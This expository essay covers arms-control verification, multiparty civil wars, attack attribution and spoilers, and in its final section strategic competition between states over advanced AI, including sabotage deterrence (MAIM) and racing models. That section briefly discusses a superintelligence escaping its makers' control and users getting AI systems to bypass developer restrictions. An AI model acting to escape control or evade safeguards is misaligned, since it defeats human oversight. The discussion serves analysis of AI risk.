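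Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman reject Baliga and Sjöström's view that Iraq was being deliberately ambiguous. They rely on work by Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly placed its own people in the inspection teams. If Koblentz is right, Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out even if he had no weapons to hide.

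Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspections would expose stocks of war material that had fallen "to a dangerously low level". In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to freeze their missile forces. They agreed to a freeze in SALT I in 1972, once they could count launchers by satellite. The agreement limited launchers because the missiles inside were not visible by satellite.

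The United States and the Soviet Union could not verify each other's intentions, but in 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials gradually realised that they could not accept such inspections either. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

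The Soviet Union built the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 in the same factory, and the two missiles had identical first stages. To tell them apart, the Americans designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, through the closed canister (Coe and Vaynman, online appendix). Each side allowed permanent monitoring at one production plant and short-notice visits to other sites. By June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

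The sensor was probably not the only reason for the agreement. Soviet leaders had also decided that the army objected to inspection mostly to hide its disorganisation. In a 1986 debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the General Staff warned that foreigners would "see all that shame", and the Politburo's political members outvoted him. It is hard to say whether inspections had become less dangerous or a new leadership wanted a deal more. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that verification matters only once both sides are seriously open to an agreement.

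Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The trade-off played no part in the interwar naval treaties, for example, and some of the other talks might have failed even without it.

They expect agreements to be easier between open societies, where inspectors have fewer secrets to stumble on, and when both sides trust a third party to report only whether a country is complying. They also expect better satellites and sensors to help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that such technology can also improve espionage, so it does not always make agreement easier. The sensor at the Soviet factory was acceptable because it measured so little, but the Soviets still complained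 that its images were a few centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a banned missile since the inspections ended. In 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its information sharing under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

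## Conflicts with more than two parties

If a ceasefire has only two parties and one of them is attacked, it knows whom to blame, but it may not know if a third armed party is nearby. A third party also brings its own demands to the settlement, and each of the other two then has two rivals, either of which might give up before it does.

### Whose consent a settlement needs

*Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham 2006) calls the actors who must approve a settlement veto players. In a war, a party has a veto if it can keep fighting alone, which does not require much strength. *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan 2009) argues that strong rebels tend to bring short wars and concessions, while weak rebels can prolong a war if they survive in remote areas, where the government cannot defeat them and they cannot force concessions. Data on pairs of governments and rebel groups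 supported many of the paper's predictions.

Signatures on a peace agreement are a poor guide to which parties can block peace. The peace agreement for Burundi of August 2000 had nineteen signatories, most of them political parties rather than armed groups. The two main rebel groups did not sign, and the war went on. The larger one made peace in 2003, but the other did not give up its weapons until 2009.

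Suppose A, B and C dispute a prize of 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each party would lose 5 by fighting. A puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, while B and C each put theirs at 40, perhaps because each expects the other two to wear each other down. A will therefore accept no less than 45, and B and C no less than 35 each. These demands add up to 115, so no division satisfies all three. If C could not fight on alone, A and B could ignore it and settle easily, since together they want only 80.

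If the other parties' demands stay fixed, adding a party with a veto can only rule out settlements. But a new party also changes what the others expect from a war, and it has its own losses to avoid. If the three parties' estimates were accurate, they would total 100 per cent and the demands would total 85, leaving 15 to share. Two parties with accurate estimates and the same costs would have only 10 to share. On this arithmetic, a third party makes agreement harder only if it adds more to the parties' overconfidence than to the total cost of fighting.

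Cunningham also argues that more veto players make private information a greater obstacle and give parties more reason to hold out. Suppose a government offers each rebel group terms that the group has an 80 per cent chance of accepting, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 80 per cent with one group, 64 per cent with two and 51 per cent with three. The last party to sign can claim whatever is left, so each would rather hold out and sign last. If A, B and C need at least 35, 25 and 25 per cent of what is being divided, and A and B have already signed for their minimum, C can demand 40 per cent.

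Shifting alliances can prevent a stable settlement even when everyone's beliefs are accurate. Suppose any two of three parties can defeat the third and take a prize worth 100, at a combined cost of 10. If all three share equally, A and B can do better by attacking C and taking 45 each. But C can then offer B 55 to switch sides, and A can respond with a better offer to B or C. A split is safe only if every pair already has at least 90. Since each party belongs to two pairs, that would require 135 in total, more than the prize is worth. A stable split exists only if war would cost the winning pair at least a third of the prize, whereas between two parties any cost of war leaves room for a deal.

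Cunningham tested the argument with monthly data on the parties to civil wars that began after the Second World War. His later book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, covers more than 200 wars. In its chapter *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration* (2012), he reports that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. The average lengths need not differ as much. For example, if 10% of wars with two veto players and 40% of wars with four lasted thirteen years, and each kind ended at a constant rate, the averages would be about 5.6 and 14 years.

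Long wars may also increase the number of veto players, because they give groups time to split and newcomers time to arm. Monthly data help address this problem by showing how many veto players there were at each point in a war, but they do not rule out a common cause, such as a government too weak to prevent new rebellions or defeat old ones. Cunningham also found that peace is shorter after wars with more veto players, so the holding condition seems harder to meet as well.

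### Sides that are not united

A conflict between two sides may have more than two parties if one side is divided. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham's *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) used annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that more divided movements were much more likely to be involved in civil war. She attributes this to greater information and commitment problems. For instance, a government may not know which faction speaks for the movement, or whether the other factions will respect an agreement that one signs.

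Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2026), in *Compound Attrition Games*, tried to model rivalry within and between coalitions together. In their model, each member chooses how much effort to make. A coalition's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and a member's share of the winnings is its share of the coalition's effort. They claim that internal discord weakens a coalition against its rivals, which can lead to a vicious cycle of fragmentation.

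Their payoff formula does not support this claim. A member's expected winnings are

(coalition's effort / total effort) × (own effort / coalition's effort) × prize,

and the coalition's effort cancels out. Suppose A makes an effort of 2 and its ally B an effort of 3, against 5 by C, for a prize of 100. The alliance wins half the time and A gets 40 per cent of the winnings, so A expects 20. If A joined C instead, it would still expect 20 (70 per cent of two sevenths of the prize). If B raised its effort by 5, A's expected winnings would drop to 13.3, exactly as they would if C did so.

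The formula also counts members' efforts to outdo one another as strength against the enemy, so in the model internal rivalry makes a coalition stronger. A model of discord would need to let members waste on each other some of the strength they could have used against the enemy. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman tested their model with a simulation based on metal and cryptocurrency prices, which provides little evidence about armed alliances. The data on divided movements are better evidence that internal rivalry matters, although they do not show how it affects a coalition's strength.

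### Waiting for others to quit first

In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) analysed wars of attrition in which *N* + *K* firms compete for *N* prizes, such as places in a market that can support only a few of them. Each firm knows how much it values a prize, but not how much the others do. How long the extra firms stay depends on whether quitting ends their losses.

Suppose five parties compete for one prize, and each pays 1 a month to stay in. They value the prize at 3, 6, 8, 10 and 11, but each knows only its own value and thinks the others' could be anything from 0 to 12. The table shows when each would quit.

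| Value of the prize to the party | If its costs stop when it quits | If its costs continue until the contest ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | at once | 0.5 months |
| 6 | at once | 2.3 months |
| 8 | at once | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 6.3 months | 11.5 months |
| 11 | wins | wins |

If parties stop incurring losses when they quit, the field falls immediately to *N* + 1 parties, which is two in this case. Parties that value the prize less quit earlier, so a party whose turn has come knows that everyone still in the contest values the prize more. If two or more opponents remain, one more departure would not win it the prize and would only leave it facing an opponent likely to outlast it. Waiting would add to its losses and gain it nothing, so it leaves, and the next party reasons in the same way. Waiting is worthwhile only when a single opponent is left, because one more departure could then win the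 prize.

If costs continue until the contest is over, a party's exit date affects its costs only if it is the last to quit, because its departure then ends the contest. It can therefore plan as if it faced a single remaining opponent. Klemperer and Bulow found that, for this reason, each firm's exit time does not depend on how many extra contestants there are or what they do. The contest in the example lasts 11.5 months and costs the five parties a total of about 58, compared with about 13 if each party's costs stop when it quits.

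Klemperer and Bulow were thinking of firms that lose sales until their industry settles on a common standard, even after they have given up on their own standard. A civil war that ruins the whole economy may be similar, since a faction that abandons its claim still suffers until the others stop fighting. Outsiders might then shorten the war by offering relief to any faction that withdraws. But the model leaves out alliances, and a real faction's withdrawal could strengthen one rival so much that the others fight harder.

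Adding parties can prolong a conflict even when only one of them has to give way, because each can wait for any of the others to do so. In the earlier example, two equal parties fought over a prize worth 12, at a cost to each of 1 a month, and the fight lasted six months on average. If three such parties compete for two such prizes, each needs to quit at only half the earlier rate, because a departure by any of them ends the contest, which then lasts eight months on average. With ten parties and nine prizes, it lasts almost eleven. In all three cases, the parties' combined losses equal, on average, the full value of the prizes.

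### Attacks that several parties could have made

Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can tell who attacked. In 1998, while preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the United States discovered intrusions into its military computer networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to introduce a model with one defender and several potential attackers.

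In the model, at most one attacker at a time has an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees evidence that may mislead it into missing an attack, seeing one that did not happen or blaming the wrong party. It gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by hitting an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough of a party's guilt. An attacker compares what it would gain with how much attacking would raise its risk of retaliation.

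Attackers affect one another even if they have no contact. Suppose A and B are equally likely to have an opportunity to attack, each uses it 40 per cent of the time, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. After an attack, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If A starts to use 80 per cent of its opportunities, the chance that A is guilty rises to 67 per cent and the chance that B is guilty falls to 33 per cent. B now has less reason to fear retaliation, so it attacks more often too. If a defender concentrated on its most aggressive opponent and ignored the rest, the others could attack and let that opponent take the blame.

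Suspicion depends on relative rates of attack, so this does not produce an endless spiral. If A and B both double their rates, they remain equally suspect. Each may also face more retaliation, because a given alarm is less likely to be false. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

Better detection can weaken deterrence, as they show with an example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. Each has an opportunity to attack a third of the time, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who is responsible. Before detection improves, two thirds of Israeli attacks look Israeli and Iran doesn't detect the rest. A third of Saudi attacks look Saudi, a third look Israeli and a third go undetected. Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia uses half, so when an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76 per cent sure that it is,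 and it retaliates. It also retaliates when an attack looks Saudi, because only Saudi attacks do.

Now suppose Iran detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is then more likely than before to be Israeli, so Iran is not sure enough who attacked to retaliate against either country. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity. This makes Iran less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli, and it stops retaliating against those too. In the new equilibrium, Israel also attacks at every opportunity, and the chance of an attack in any period rises from 43 to 67 per cent.

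Being able to identify some attacks with certainty can also make attacks more frequent, even with a single attacker. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but that appears in only a quarter of their attacks. When a suspected attack does not contain the code, the United States has more reason to think it is a false alarm and becomes less willing to retaliate. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, North Korea then attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

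Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model. The defender can reduce false alarms, detect more attacks and correctly identify who launched the newly detected ones, or detect more attacks of every kind without changing how well it can tell the attackers apart. These results, like those about harmful improvements, assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement they didn't know about could not make the defender worse off.

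An attacker can also imitate someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In the model, the best party to imitate is one that attacks often and is easy to identify, because a defender that sees signs of that party readily blames it. A party with a bad reputation may therefore have trouble showing that it has stopped fighting, since others have reason to imitate it when they attack.

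A defender that can commit to a policy in advance suffers fewer attacks from every opponent. The best policy usually involves more retaliation than the defender would choose after the event, but may involve less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Baliga and colleagues recommend concentrating threats on the parties whose behaviour they are most likely to change, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. They assume the defender always wants to punish a party it knows to be guilty, so their model leaves out doubt about the defender's willingness to retaliate, which weakens many real threats.

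### Groups that want the agreement to fail

A ceasefire can also break down when both sides know who attacked. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that Sparta could have misjudged Athens because an Athenian ally or junior commander acted against the wishes of Athens' leaders. Groups that oppose an agreement, which political scientists call spoilers, can create this kind of doubt on purpose. Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, argue that extremists use violence to exploit the negotiating moderates' uncertainty about each other. After an attack, one side has to decide whether the other side's moderates were unable or unwilling to stop it.

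An attack by extremists damages trust more when the moderates on their side seem able to prevent it. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the moderates are willing to restrain their extremists, and it will keep the agreement as long as that chance is at least two thirds. If the moderates are strong, the chance of a major attack in a given month is 10 per cent when they are willing to prevent it and 60 per cent when they are not. By Bayes' rule, an attack lowers the government's estimate from 80 to 40 per cent, and it abandons the agreement. If the moderates are weak, the chance of an attack is 50 per cent even when they try to prevent it, and still 60 per cent when they do not. An attack then lowers the estimate only to 77 per cent, and the government keeps the agreement.

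Kydd and Walter's main evidence is the timing and effect of violence by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, during the peace process between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Bombings in the autumn of 1993, soon after the first agreement, did not stop the talks. In 1994 only 35 per cent of Israelis believed that the PLO could control terrorism. In January 1996 the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, won 88 per cent of the vote in the first Palestinian election, and Israelis began to expect more of him. Bombings in February and March killed dozens of people, and Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply. In May the Labor government lost power to Benjamin Netanyahu, who was much more sceptical of the agreements.

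The sequence fits the argument, but other explanations fit it too. Israel killed Hamas's chief bomb-maker in January 1996, the same month as the Palestinian election, so the attacks may have been revenge. Kydd and Walter reply that Palestinian groups did not generally respond in kind to Israeli actions, but the study they cite covers 1991 to 1995 and cannot show what prompted the attacks of 1996. Netanyahu also won by only about one percentage point, so many things could have decided the result. Even if Hamas attacked for revenge, Kydd and Walter could still be right about why Israelis reacted more strongly than before.

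In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the Good Friday Agreement survived an attack four months after it was signed, when the Real IRA bombed the town of Omagh in August 1998. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Northern Ireland Good Friday Agreement*, the bomb killed 28 people and wounded more than 200, and the group then apologised and called for a ceasefire. The agreement probably survived partly because the Real IRA had openly broken with the main IRA over the peace process, and the leaders of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the main IRA, condemned the bombing. This made it harder to see the attack as a sign that Sinn Féin's leaders had negotiated in bad faith.

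Negotiators can reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on what the moderates must do, so that the other side can judge their efforts even when an attack succeeds. The Wye agreement of October 1998 made Israeli withdrawals depend on Palestinian steps such as arresting suspects and collecting weapons, which the CIA would monitor. Netanyahu signed it even though Hamas had launched ten attacks in the preceding months. But such steps can make moderates less popular among their own people. If Arafat acted too harshly against Hamas, he risked driving Palestinians towards more militant groups, which would have left him less able to prevent the next attack.

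## Rival AI projects of states

States and their companies compete to develop advanced AI by buying chips, building data centres and hiring researchers. These states are not at war with each other, but one that expects to lose the competition might sabotage its rival's project or start a war to stop it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how fear of a rival's AI could lead to conflict between the United States and its adversaries. If only one country had AI that outperformed people at most cognitive tasks, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on other countries indefinitely. Even if such an advantage is impossible, foreign governments may attack if they fear it enough. They may also see a private company's work as an extension of its government's power, as Chinese military researchers did with Google DeepMind after its AlphaGo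 program mastered the board game Go.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two explanations of war to competition over AI and considers the commitment problem the more serious. A country with a decisive advantage could break all its earlier promises, and no other country could punish it. Powell's calculation about a rival's growing strength applies here in an extreme form, because a state that waits may lose its independence, not just part of a revenue.

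### What outsiders can and cannot see

Power use, supply chains and satellite images of data centres give clues to how much computing power a country has. Outsiders find it much harder to learn which algorithms run there, what unreleased systems can do and what their owners want them for. Delaney expects this to get harder still as developers keep their best models private for longer, though a few well-placed spies could still learn a good deal.

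A state that counts a rival's chips can underestimate or overestimate the rival's AI program, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies spent on theirs, partly through better algorithms. A state could also see chips stockpiled for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that they were for a secret AI project.

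Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is secretly building a system that would let it dominate A. B then buys a huge stock of chips. B would certainly buy them for a secret project, but without one there is still a 30 per cent chance that it would buy them for a cloud service. By Bayes' rule, A should now put the chance of a secret project at 27 per cent. If A would lose 100 by being dominated and 20 by carrying out a successful preventive attack, it attacks once that chance exceeds 20 per cent, so it attacks here even though B is probably building a cloud service.

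Spying could correct this mistake, but a spy who can judge how advanced a project is may also be able to steal its secrets. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with arms inspections.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Better information can also affect how carefully the rivals work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a formal model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus care. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

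A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Two such enemies could each have a capability anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither knows even its own capability, each chooses a care level of 0.5, where the extra safety from slightly more care exactly offsets the lower chance of winning. If both capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as the size of its lead, because otherwise the other could overtake it by taking no care. The average lead is one third, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

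Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table shows the results of applying their model to two teams in three cases.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 0.5 | Risk of disaster, *e* = 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
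| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every column, but real developers know roughly how good they are, so the last two rows are more relevant. Publishing capabilities makes no difference in the first case, helps in the second and does harm in the third, so the model gives no general reason for or against openness. It assumes that the first AI decides everything and that nobody attacks anyone else's project.

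### Whether a lead could disarm a rival

A decisive lead would end the contest as complete defeat ends a war, because the losers could no longer resist, whatever they intended. For this to happen, according to Katzke and Futerman, AI would have to improve so suddenly that other states could neither catch up nor intervene, and it would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents.

The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose B has ten nuclear-armed submarines, any one of which could do 40 units of damage, and A would gain 10 by attacking. As before, a 25 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter A. If A's AI could find and destroy each submarine with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, at least one would survive 65 per cent of the time. To bring that chance below 25 per cent, A would need a success rate above 97 per cent for each submarine. But if a new sensor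 revealed every submarine at once, a large fleet would be no safer than a single submarine.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a lead will appear. They argue that progress may stay gradual, and they described China as only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. A country that fell behind might steal the leader's model, and it could protect its nuclear forces against AI-aided attacks. In his own essay, Delaney nevertheless sees a more than 50 per cent chance that the sole owner of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent.

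How much a lead matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI systems could soon do AI research without human help, and that a small lead in time could then become a large lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes one country's AI 1.4 times as capable as the other's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. It would still be uncertain whether a country with a 64-fold lead could find all of its rival's submarines.

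### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would be decisive, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They do not try to settle the first assumption, but argue that if both hold, a race would be dangerous even for the country that expected to win it.

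The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. The leader could avoid this risk only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about its progress or thought they might still win. Katzke and Futerman reject the first possibility because a race makes little sense against rivals that aren't racing, and the second because a project of that size would be hard to hide. The third requires a race so close that no state could slow down for safety without falling behind. Spying doesn't remove the problem, because rivals that can steal the leader's work will keep up, and those that can't may attack.

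The country that builds superintelligence might also lose control of it. An AI strong enough to defeat any army would threaten its makers as well, and a jump in capability large enough to be decisive would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have as much power over their own country as it had over others. Katzke and Futerman consider this a threat to the democracy that American advocates of racing want to defend.

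Despite these dangers, holding back isn't necessarily better, since a rival might not do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If it doesn't build one, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds one, but would hold back if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent.

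Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. These last two figures assume that the table lists the column player's payoff first, as it must for their argument to work. With these payoffs, each state should hold back unless it is more than 89 per cent sure that the other will race. This supports their claim that states could cooperate even if they could not check compliance very well.

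The threshold is high because the payoffs make a state that holds back alone only slightly worse off than one in a two-sided race. If falling under a rival's control were worth −100 instead of 0, each state would race once it saw more than a 7 per cent chance that the other would. If a two-sided race were also very bad, say −40, the threshold would still be only 12 per cent. Katzke and Futerman treat falling under a rival's control as one of the worst outcomes for a state, so the lower thresholds seem to fit their assumptions better.

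AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation* gives each state a payoff of 95 for mutual cooperation, 100 for dominating the other and −100 for being dominated. A state certain of success would gain 5 by betraying a cooperative rival, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even if the other holds back. But if an attempt to dominate has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in a loss of 100 instead, cooperation is better. War and loss of control could easily create such a risk. The disagreement about which game states are playing is therefore largely about how sure their leaders are that they could win safely.

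### Threatening to disable AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other by threatening to disable rival AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance might first secretly interfere with the training of the rival's models, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres and finally use missiles. To make the arrangement more stable, states would tell each other which projects they would not accept, avoid fortifying their data centres and allow some inspection.

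This threat is meant to deter a rival by making it expect its project to fail, whereas a residual deterrent depends on surviving an attack and hitting back. Suppose B can spend 10 on a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds. The threat deters B only if A has more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. If A would also do 40 of damage elsewhere whenever it stopped the project, the threshold would fall to about 64 per cent.

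*Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, questions whether sabotage can be so reliable. Engineers can restart training from a saved copy, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises simulating an AI race, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed both down. If an attack every six months set a project back by three months, a two-year project would take four years. That delay may not deter a state that hopes the project will let it dominate the world. Threatening other targets would be a stronger deterrent but would carry a greater risk of war.

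Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who argue that a state that gives up its project loses much the same as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well pursue the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow such a state down, because it would have to spend money protecting its data centres. It might also choose safer methods if rivals threatened the most dangerous ones first. These benefits are real, but they would not stop the race.

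*Visibility.* Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can already find and damage the largest AI projects, which need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. But the AI Frontiers commentary, published a month before their essay, warned that a state might miss a better algorithm or discover a sudden advance too late. States would also need to watch many laboratories at once. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state cannot make a believable threat to act when a rival goes too far if it cannot see when that happens.

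Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a project worth stopping is a large fleet of AI systems that design their successors without human help. They expect this stage to last for months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The MIRI essay warns that this stage might be shorter, and that AI takes over research gradually, with no obvious moment when a rival should object. It proposes much earlier limits, on advanced chip production or on how much computing power a country gathers in one place, although these would delay some of AI's benefits.

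Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down its power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a rival might not notice when AI systems went from doing most of the research to doing all of it.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that victims can trace a nuclear missile to its source but may be unable to tell who is behind an attack by AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. This seems right about deterring the developer, but attribution still seems to matter after the sabotage. A government that blames the wrong country may retaliate against a state that did nothing, and a third country might sabotage a project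 to start a fight between two others.

In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think this threat could deter the sabotage on which the arrangement depends. Suppose an attack by state A would cut its chance of being dominated by a rival from 50 to 25 per cent, and A would lose 100 if dominated. The attack is then worth 25 to A. If A would lose 500 in a nuclear war, it should not attack when the risk of starting one is above 5 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this risk comes from the race itself, and that agreed stages of escalation would reduce it. Agreed stages might do so if both sides interpreted each one the same way.

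MAIM also requires governments to accept its logic before a crisis begins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that there may always be some leader who is unaware of it, and expects the deterrence to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival governments in. States would have to maintain that balance deliberately, although each would gain by quietly improving its own defences.

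### Promising restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could avert a preventive war by earning enough trust that it would not threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift, is that penalties that matter to a country today may mean little to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift, is that new leaders may have different aims, and the same leaders may change their minds once domination is within reach.

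Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state pays and whether its later behaviour affects the cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not mind, and other countries may be too weak to punish it |
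| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets must be worth more than domination |

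They work through a game for each signal. In the tying-hands game, A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A first makes a promise, and will lose *m* if it breaks it. B then decides whether to attack, in which case each side loses *c*. If B doesn't attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. If A uses it, B loses *V*B, and A gains *V*D if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

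Let *c* be 20, *V*D be 50 and *V*B be 100. If *m* is 60, even an aggressive A would lose 10 by breaking its promise, so it would keep the promise. B can work this out and has no reason to attack. Both types of A make the promise, because B would attack if they didn't. B therefore learns nothing about A's intentions from the promise, but doesn't need to know them. Patell and Guest show that both types hold back in this way only if *m* is at least as large as *V*D.

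If *m* is only 30, an aggressive A gains 20 by breaking its promise. It still makes the promise, because it loses nothing until it breaks it. B then has to rely on what it already believed about A, and attacks if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is more than 20 per cent.

Sunk costs don't help B tell the types apart. To avoid an attack, a restrained A would pay up to 20, the cost of the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it would also gain 50 from domination. An aggressive A would therefore make any payment that a restrained A would make.

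In one variant, tying hands can reveal A's type. This requires an aggressive A to consider leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as war, perhaps because B might catch up. If the penalty for breaking the promise is also at least 70, an aggressive A would rather be attacked than make the promise, so only a restrained A makes it. This seems an unlikely way to keep the peace, because it works only if aggressive states choose war.

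The type shift weakens any promise that depends on A staying restrained. In Patell and Guest's formula, B attacks if the chance that A turns aggressive is more than *c* / *V*B, or 20 per cent in the example. But if the penalty for breaking the promise is 60 and an aggressive A would gain only 50, neither type would break it, so a change from restrained to aggressive does no harm. The formula matters only if the new leaders would gain more than 60 from domination.

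Assets held by a third party might provide a penalty that large. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest note that nobody knows how much would be enough, that the assets might become trivial as the economy grew, and that a sufficiently powerful United States could take them back by force. It would then have to strike the host country and its victim at the same time, which would be harder than striking the victim alone.

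A stronger measure, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make it impossible for the United States to use AI to destroy another state. Its AI could either lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. But users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and rivals would have to be sure that there was no secret system without the guarantee. An apparently harmless system might also help invent new weapons or build a successor that would not refuse. Weapons that could fire only in response to an attack would have a similar weakness, because their owner might trigger them with false evidence of one.

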